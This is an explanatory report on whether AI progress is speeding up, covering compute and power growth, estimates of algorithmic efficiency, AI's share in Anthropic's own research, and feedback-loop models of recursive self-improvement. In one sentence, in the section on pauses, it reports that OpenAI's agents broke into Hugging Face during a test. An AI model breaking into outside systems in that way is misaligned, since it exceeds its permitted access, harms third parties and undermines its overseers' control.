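*Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*, in Modern Power Systems, summarises a joint report by Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI. The report forecasts that a single training run could need more than four gigawatts by 2030, and that total power capacity for AI in the United States will grow from about five gigawatts in 2025 to more than 50 in 2030. A tenfold increase over five years is about 58% a year. By contrast, the power demand of the largest training runs has more than doubled every year for a decade. The largest runs can continue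 growing at that rate for a while by using a larger share of total capacity, but that share can't grow indefinitely.

### Could AI speed up the hardware itself?

Better AI could eventually loosen these limits by designing better chips, planning factories and running construction robots. The growth rates of both price-performance and production could then rise.

There is little sign yet that the supply of computing power is growing at a rising rate. Epoch AI (2025) reported in November that gigawatt-scale data centres could take two years or less to build. A year later its estimate was 2.1 years. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that construction is getting faster.

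Chips provide slightly better evidence of acceleration. Their performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, compared with a historical rate that Epoch AI puts at about 30%. But price-performance was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so the 49% average depends heavily on its start and end dates.

AI is also unlikely to have caused much of that jump. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024 after years of design work, and AI systems could do far less engineering then than they can now. Because chips take years to design, any help AI gives designers in 2026 will mostly appear in chips that go on sale in later years. The first convincing sign that AI is speeding up chip development would be several generations in a row that each arrive after a shorter gap or improve more than the one before, without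 a matching increase in the number of engineers.

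## Are AI algorithms improving at a rising rate?

AI algorithms are improving fast, but there is no good evidence that the rate of improvement is rising. Estimates of the yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given result range from less than twofold to about 60-fold, largely because researchers have measured different things. The error margins are so wide that the rate of improvement could have doubled in recent years without researchers being able to detect it.

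### Measuring progress by the compute it saves

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency indirectly, by tracking how much training compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If that amount falls to a third within a year, efficiency has tripled. The term "algorithmic" is loose, because the measure usually also includes gains from better training data.

Gains in efficiency multiply with growth in compute. If efficiency triples in a year and developers also use five times as much compute, the result is the same as using 15 times as much compute with the old methods. Researchers call this combined quantity effective compute. At those rates, effective compute doubles every 3.1 months, compared with 7.6 months for efficiency alone and 5.2 months for compute alone. Better algorithms account for about 40% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

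All of this is still exponential growth. If growth were double-exponential, with the logarithmic growth rate rising by a fifth each year, a 3-fold gain in efficiency one year would be followed by gains of 3.7-fold, 4.9-fold and 6.7-fold in the next three years.

Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the performance level chosen as the target. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easier target would make algorithms look less important, because early models could soon have reached it with more compute. A harder target would make them look more important, because early models might have needed enormous compute to reach it.

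### Why the estimates differ

The most widely quoted estimate of algorithmic progress, about threefold a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They analysed more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their 95% interval was five to 14 months, or roughly 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year. Anson Ho, the study's first author, reports in his Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* that a later calculation with updated data gave a much wider interval, 1.5- to 64-fold a year.

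*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of sixfold a year. It assumes that

C = k·ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the benefit from additional compute and b the quality of its algorithms and data. To find k, the team compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of the same generation share their methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

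The result is very sensitive to k. The values of k from the first two Llama generations give rates of fivefold and fourfold a year, but the value from Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, and the full range is one- to 50-fold. The higher figure for Llama 3.1 isn't a sign of acceleration, because the team applied each value of k to the same history of leading models. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms for their time instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

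The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports still higher rates. For each of various levels of a combined benchmark score, MIRI drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to levels with many record-setting models was 57-fold.

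Rates for individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. Grok 3 was the first model at the level with the highest rate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less compute. Algorithms can't have improved that much in a week. Without Grok 3, the rate is still more than 3,000-fold a year, so other unusual models must affect that level too.

A direct comparison of two models makes MIRI's overall result more plausible. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model performed better but took about a tenth of the compute to train. At that pace, training efficiency would improve about 40-fold a year.

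### Catching up is easier than leading

MIRI measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to reach a level of capability that has already been achieved. Frontier progress is how quickly better algorithms would raise the highest level of capability if compute stayed fixed. A research feedback loop running on a fixed stock of chips would need frontier progress.

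Developers can catch up to leading models faster through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the original. A developer trying to set a new record can't use this shortcut because there is no stronger model to learn from.

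Frontier progress is harder to measure because researchers need to know how well older algorithms would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave them at the time. They usually estimate this from smaller models, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did with Llama.

A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that its estimate was too high even for catch-up progress. Developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, and newer models often reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. Still, the critic and the author made similar forecasts. For the year to September 2026, the critic expected the compute needed to reach one particular score to fall about 13-fold, and the author expected 20-fold.

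### Gains that grow with scale

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have improved a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds that hard to believe, because the two models' algorithms aren't very different. One possible explanation is that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by retraining small language models with and without particular innovations, to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it 7.9-fold, well below the 21.7-fold reduction expected from multiplying their separate effects.

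The transformer, the design behind most current language models, saved more compute at larger scales. It needed about an eighth as much compute as its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2023 gives an estimated gain of 352-fold. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data added a factor of 3.7, and the remaining changes a factor of 2.6. The total was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and most of it came from the first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale. But the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations and the estimate is for models trained with about 10²², so it relies on a very long extrapolation.

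If the extrapolation is right, measured efficiency can grow exponentially without any new ideas. If developers kept using the same type of transformer and increased training compute about fourfold a year, their measured efficiency would grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale. It wouldn't grow at all relative to an older transformer that scales equally well.

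Faster growth in compute could then look like faster algorithmic progress. If compute began to grow tenfold a year, the same relationship would raise the 63% to about 120%. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if developers have enough training compute to use them. In that case, even a sudden large improvement in algorithms would add little capability until compute caught up.

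Better data may explain more of the efficiency gains than better model designs do. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined yearly model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. In training runs of 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, while better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together, they improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year.

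Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate is lower than threefold. Their models were too small to benefit from many innovations, and they didn't test synthetic data, which AI models generate. Most of the newer datasets were also better selections from the same collection of web pages. Developers can't keep making large gains by reselecting from the same pages, so this source of progress could slow unless they find or generate good new data.

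### Is the rate itself rising?

Some of these estimates, taken in order of publication, look like a double exponential:

| Study | What it measured | Period | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Leading models | up to 2025 | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
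| MIRI | Catching up | 2023–2025 | 16- to 57-fold | 2–3 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Gains reconstructed from experiments | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| Patel and Han | Small language models | 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold | 18 months |

Over the first four rows, the doubling time falls from 16 months to two or three, but these studies cover different tasks and define progress differently. The last two rows don't fit the pattern. Gundlach and colleagues find a slower rate than Ho and colleagues for the same years, and Patel and Han find the slowest rate of all, using data that run to 2025.

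A rising rate should be visible within a single data series. The 2024 study can't show one because it assumed a constant rate of progress. MIRI's data come closer to a test. When the sample starts in July 2024 instead of March 2023, the median rate rises from 16- to 17-fold a year and the weighted average from 57- to 71-fold. The median suggests steady progress, while the average suggests a small acceleration. This is weak evidence either way, because the two samples overlap and a few unusual models can shift the average.

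Better evidence would require much more precise estimates. Suppose researchers measured efficiency in two successive periods and found a threefold yearly gain in the first. If both estimates were as precise as the 2024 study first reported, and their errors were independent, the second period's yearly gain would have to reach about 6.5-fold to differ by two standard errors. With the later, wider interval, it would have to reach about 45-fold. If the growth rate doubled every five years, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold after five years, a change large enough to detect with the narrower interval but not the wider one.

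Ho thinks progress may have sped up with the growth of post-training, the further training that turns a general language model into a useful assistant or a better problem solver. His best guess is that algorithmic efficiency, including post-training, now improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of two- to 50-fold. But he is unsure how fast efficiency was improving before post-training became important, and developers publish little about how much compute they use for it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that the combined growth of compute and algorithmic efficiency "may be accelerating". The available estimates can neither confirm this nor rule it out.

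### The falling price of a given ability

The price of using AI at a fixed level of performance is a second measure of progress. Prices are public, whereas training compute is often secret. However, prices reflect the cost of running a model rather than training it, and they also depend on hardware and profit margins.

Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the price per token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes) was falling between nine- and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. The median was 50-fold, or 200-fold on data since January 2024, which suggests a large acceleration. Newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question, however, so the price of an answer may have fallen more slowly.

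In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) counted those tokens and calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the most advanced models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models grew larger and reasoned for longer.

The study also estimated how much of the price fall came from better algorithms. It used open-weight models, which any company can run, so competition should keep profit margins low. After removing the fall in hardware prices, the team attributed the remaining threefold yearly gain to algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, that is between half and two-thirds of the overall fall. Better hardware and lower margins would explain the rest. For example, the team suspected that competition caused a sudden drop in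 the price of closed models in one middle band of scores, because open-weight models showed no such drop.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines an estimate from these prices with three estimates of training efficiency and gets about 2.5-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the threefold figure is close to the 2024 study's result and to a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. These figures don't show acceleration, but they can't rule it out, because one covers training up to 2023 and another covers the cost of running models in 2024 and 2025.

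Prices also fall faster at higher levels of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that, on a test of graduate-level science questions, prices fell 31-fold per year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. As models improve, researchers can add higher bands to their data, so the average decline may speed up even if the rate within each band stays constant. This could explain part of the increase from 50- to 200-fold.

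More recent prices point to a slowdown. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that list prices per token, adjusted for model capability, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10 to 59%. That is much slower than the other estimates, partly because the index covers models across the market instead of only the cheapest at each capability level. The entire decline came in 2025. Prices were roughly flat from January to July 2026, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise.

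A few months of flat prices don't show that algorithms have stopped improving. Prices fell in steps as new models arrived, and half of the total change came in February and September 2025. Chip rental prices also rose 30% in early 2026. If AI companies passed on the full increase, it would have cancelled about half of the price decline expected over seven months at the 2025 rate.

The price of a completed task would be more informative, because it includes any change in the number of tokens a model uses. Zhu couldn't establish that this price, adjusted for quality, had fallen, but Zhu had token counts from only one point in mid-2026 and had to apply them to earlier months. Emberson and Roodman (2026) estimated that the cost of completing tasks had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's series can't test that estimate because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's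 cost frontier.

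## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI is speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic, where this is probably the main reason models now improve about twice as fast as before October 2025. Even researchers who have seen the company's internal data are very uncertain about the size of the effect, because much of the data can be interpreted in more than one way. Anthropic also redacted most of the key evidence from its publications, so outsiders can't check it. Nobody has yet shown that each improvement in AI increases the effect enough to keep the growth rate rising.

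If the growth rate keeps rising, the most likely cause will be a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research more and more as it improves. AI's effect on AI research is therefore the most direct indicator of a shift to double-exponential growth.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses "recursive gain" for cases where a system helps build a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work. By its definition, recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from each system to the next, so one helpful model isn't enough.

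### Shares, speedups and uplift

Reports on AI's role in research mix up three quantities: the share of the work that AI does, the speedup of single tasks, and the uplift of the whole research programme. The feedback loop depends on the uplift of the whole programme, which is usually much smaller than the speedup of single tasks. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows why:

speedup of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

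Here p is the share of the original working time that AI affects, and s is how many times faster AI makes that part. If AI makes work that took 80% of the time ten times as fast, the whole job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Tenfold speedup | Hundredfold speedup | Unlimited speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
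| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the 80% example, the work that AI doesn't help with now takes up 71% of people's time. Making the AI another ten times faster raises the overall speedup only from 3.6x to 4.8x, while extending its help from 80% to 95% of the work raises it to 6.9x.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but researchers who can get code with almost no effort will ask for programs they would never have written themselves. They produce far more code, though much of the extra code matters less than what they wrote before.

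Research also needs experiments, which take time to run on chips no matter how fast the staff work. If staff work and experiments each took half of a model's development time, making staff work 3.6 times as fast would make the whole programme only 1.6 times as fast.

### The companies' own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The number of lines each engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose more steeply in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

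Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. A research note from METR calls it plausible that AI makes Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, though a twofold gain is far below an eightfold gain.

The share of code that AI writes also depends on which code is counted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once said that AI already wrote 90% of the code at his company, then added that this was true "on many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the average across the company at about 50% at the time. The share can't exceed 100%, so it has to level off soon even if the feedback loop gets stronger.

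Anthropic's other series measures research more directly. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did the work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work met that standard. The rise is steep, but the resulting speedup could be small. If Claude did that 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast.

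OpenAI has announced a single milestone rather than a series of measurements. In September 2026 it said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Cunningham and colleagues also quote a July statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, so much of the growth reflects how little OpenAI had used such models before.

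Employees' estimates are much higher. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. By October they estimated a gain of about twelvefold from the best internal model, which The Indian Express describes as double what they had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. Taken literally, these estimates would suggest that AI's contribution to its own development is growing quickly.

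These self-reports are poor evidence, though. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October answers very weak because staff gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and question framing of the company's staff survey. METR's own survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4x to 2x, and its experiment with early-2025 models found that AI made programmers less productive.

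### What AI can do without people

If AI still needs people for some essential part of research, those people's time limits how much AI can speed it up. One way to look for such a part is to let AI agents work alone. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. These two cases show that an agent can complete all the engineering without producing acceptable research, but they can't establish a general rate of failure, and newer models may do better.

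METR tested a narrower kind of research with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, an average of about 4% per step. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each further 1% took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, mostly on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to try to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions.

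Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot can quickly pick the apples on the low branches, but then it helps less because the rest are out of its reach. If research works this way, each new model could bring a burst of easy gains that soon runs out. Progress would accelerate steadily only if each successive model could make enough new improvements to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding them.

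AI agents seem to be able to do more than before. Cunningham and colleagues report that models now generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have eight to 40 hours, though the models still fail most complex debugging problems. The models' judgement has also improved. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

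### How much of Anthropic's speedup comes from AI?

In August 2026 Anthropic's public risk report described the speedup from AI as significant but still less than twofold. According to Benzinga (2026), the company had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests could no longer measure further gains. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the unpublished version gave a central estimate just below twofold and called a speedup above twofold plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the report's leading indicators.

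Anthropic's safety policy uses a twofold speedup as its threshold. In September the company's system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the pace attributable to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatic acceleration, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*.

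The published estimates of how much AI speeds up its own development can't show that the speedup is growing, because they overlap and cover different sets of models. Zvi lists a speedup of at least 1.5 from the Opus 5.5 card, about 1.7 from the later Haiku 5.5 card, and about 1.9 from METR, which makes the pace seem to rise within weeks. But METR explained that its figure was higher than the Haiku card's because it included newer, unreleased models.

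METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think these factors could account for how long it had lasted.

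If AI accounted for 80% of the additional 0.9 in an acceleration of 1.9, its uplift was about 1.6, meaning it made research about 1.6 times as fast. Progress without AI would have run at 1.18 times the old pace, and 1.9/1.18 is about 1.6. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. With the same 80% share, AI's uplift would then be between about 1.2 and 2.1. These figures leave out any help that AI was already giving before October 2025. The Opus 5.5 card and METR's estimate could both be right, since the overall pace can double without AI alone having doubled it.

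The estimate also depends on how one measures capability. METR's result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and was 1.4 with models from all developers included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR warned that the index could exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

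Hyperdimensional reports that some researchers at rival companies were sceptical, pointing to the redactions and to Anthropic's spending on compute, which appears to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but final training runs use only a small part of an AI company's research compute. OpenAI, for example, used about 90% of its research compute for experiments in 2024. Faster growth in compute for experiments could therefore have contributed to the acceleration even if training compute kept growing at the old rate.

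Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He defended the redactions, saying that details of the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

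### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

AI can speed up research considerably without starting a self-sustaining acceleration, in which growth gets faster even if people and compute stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers to estimate how strong the feedback loop between AI and AI research would have to be to start one.

One is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort (staff and compute for experiments). They assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year. The return is then 1, so a 1% increase in effort eventually raises efficiency by 1%.

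In Epoch AI's data, gaining one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes about 15% more effective compute, which can come from better algorithms or more chips. If the return to research effort is 1, making algorithms 15% more efficient takes 15% more research effort.

The loop can therefore sustain itself if each additional ECI point makes AI useful enough to raise research effort by at least 15%. The actual increase per point is the third number, and the least certain. To estimate it, Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported and assumed there was none when Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Claude had gained 16 ECI points in the meantime, which implies an increase of about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, but they think the figure is rising, because recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones did.

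The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, which is disputed. The table shows the threshold for three estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Required increase in research effort per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, at the largest scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
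| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold (Anson Ho's later guess) | 2.1 | 7% |

If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a 9% increase per point is enough and the loop already sustains itself. But research effort may be growing more than threefold a year now that companies run so many coding agents, which would lower the return on that effort and raise the threshold above 9%.

The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think staff overestimate their uplift, and note that labour is only one input to research. In one estimate they cite, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour's weight in research is also one-third, making staff four times as productive multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That would be 3% per ECI point, a fifth of what the loop needs.

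That is close to the most prominent sceptical estimate. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam concluded from his own model that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Studies of past software research also find diminishing returns. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated how much earlier advances in software and AI algorithms help later ones. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as showing that φ in the research equation is below 1, so any acceleration would have to come from AI adding to the research effort. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has sped up but that each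 unit of it costs more than the last, and they conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find.

Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports Tom Davidson's argument that perhaps only a few dozen top researchers drive the biggest advances in AI. A company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies of it, which is part of the case for a strong feedback loop, in which AI speeds up its own development.

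In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam doubts that a million copies of an AI would help much. In the experiments he reviews, running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner but does little to help them solve harder ones. If the same holds for AI research, a million copies would work through known ideas quickly and then get stuck where a few hundred would. Naam notes that the experimental data are thin and that better ways of dividing up problems could change the result.

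The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to progress in AI research as it has in mathematics, Noahpinion reports. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By the autumn of 2026, AI had produced a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Patel thinks AI research, like mathematics, offers many easy gains to an enormously persistent system. The apple-picking model predicts the same burst of gains, so the disagreement is about how much more AI could achieve afterwards.

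Amodei wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. This conflicts less with Cunningham and colleagues than it seems to, because people use the term for different things. Hyperdimensional distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology is a key input into its own production, from a strong form. AI meets the weak definition, as iron tools did when people used them to make more iron. Cunningham and colleagues calculate whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate progress without growth in outside inputs.

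Forecasts of when AI will do long research projects on its own are more tentative. According to a paper that 22 researchers published on 28 September 2026, some extrapolations suggest that AI will automate months-long projects around mid-2028. Automating them would sharply increase the share of work AI can do, but the uplift would still depend on whatever AI can't speed up.

### Could scarce compute break the loop?

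If AI labour becomes plentiful, compute for experiments is the input most likely to hold research back. Researchers test ideas by training models, so new ideas add little without the compute to test them. How much a shortage of compute would slow research depends on whether more or better thinking can replace experiments.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour multiplies but compute for experiments stays fixed, assuming both inputs start with equal weight.

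| Ease of replacing experiments with labour | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult (σ = 0.5) | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| Intermediate (σ = 1) | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| Easy (σ = 2) | 30-fold | 2,550-fold |

If AI researchers cannot easily substitute for compute, even a vast supply of them can at most double research effort. After that, research can expand only as fast as the supply of compute, which has been growing at a fairly steady rate, so the loop would raise the pace of progress only once. If substitution is easy, limited compute would hardly slow the loop.

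Nobody knows which row is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that a company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, labour and compute are hard to substitute for each other.

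AI could help researchers get more out of a fixed supply of chips by choosing better experiments and catching mistakes before they waste a run. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions suggests that AI's judgement on such choices is improving. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. But if the most valuable improvements show their benefit only at large scale, researchers will need bigger experiments as models grow, which would use up some of the saved compute.

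METR found no evidence at Anthropic of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Outsiders can't check the conclusion, since Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Even if no obstacle appears in those 12 months, one could still appear once AI labour is far more plentiful.

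### Pauses and the measured pace

The pace of AI research also depends on companies' decisions. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It also held back its largest planned run until the end of that month. In September it announced another pause, covering training in which its most capable models use tools. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks but still finished training three internal models between July and October.

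Pauses like these can make a trend look too slow if it ends during the pause, or too fast if it starts just after. Suppose a company's models normally improve by one ECI point a month. The company stops training for two months while its researchers keep working on better methods, and a month later it finishes a model three points better than the last. The series shows no progress for two months and then three times the usual pace, although the research never changed speed.

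Longer slowdowns would be harder to correct for. When Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. If companies do slow down, a steady pace in 2027 will not by itself show that the feedback loop is weak. Researchers would also need to know how much compute and staff time the companies held back, and how much AI sped up the remaining work.

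## Have measured AI capabilities accelerated, and are they still accelerating?

Measured AI capabilities accelerated in 2024, when the main indices began rising about twice as fast as before. The indices then rose at a fairly steady pace until September 2026. Newer results may show a second acceleration, but they come from a few models and mostly from one company. The best measures also mostly cover programming and mathematics, so they provide little information about work that depends on judgment.

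### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematical ability, and a measure based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

The mathematics index combines several benchmarks that differ in difficulty and scoring. To put all models on one scale, Epoch AI used item response theory, a method from educational testing:

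chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure and ranked them by how well they forecast later results. In the formulas below, t is time and y is the index or, for METR's measure, the logarithm of the horizon.

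| Curve | Formula for y | Meaning for the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Steady exponential growth |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Two exponentials, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with at most one break | The slope changes once or not at all | Steady growth or a trend break |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | The growth rate rises, but ever more slowly |
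| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The growth rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The growth rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b·exp(ct) | Double-exponential growth |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The horizon becomes infinite at a fixed date |

From 2023 onward, the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration rather than a single straight-line trend. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit the three measures best overall. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer, and OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. These models scored higher than others from the start, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast.

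This result favours a trend break over a double exponential. The pace changed when companies adopted a new way of training models, and after that, a straight line fitted the reasoning models well. A double exponential gives no particular reason to expect a change at that time.

But the test doesn't exclude a double exponential. On each individual measure, several accelerating curves forecast about as well as the split. Reasoning models had also existed for only 19 months, which left little time for their own trend to curve. And Epoch AI chose the split after seeing that progress had sped up around the time these models appeared, which gave the split an advantage that cross-validation can't remove.

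"Reasoning" is also an imprecise label for what changed. Over the same few months, companies began using more computing power to answer each question and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, the faster pace may not last. Companies can raise reinforcement learning's share of training compute from almost nothing to a large fraction only once. After that, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training compute.

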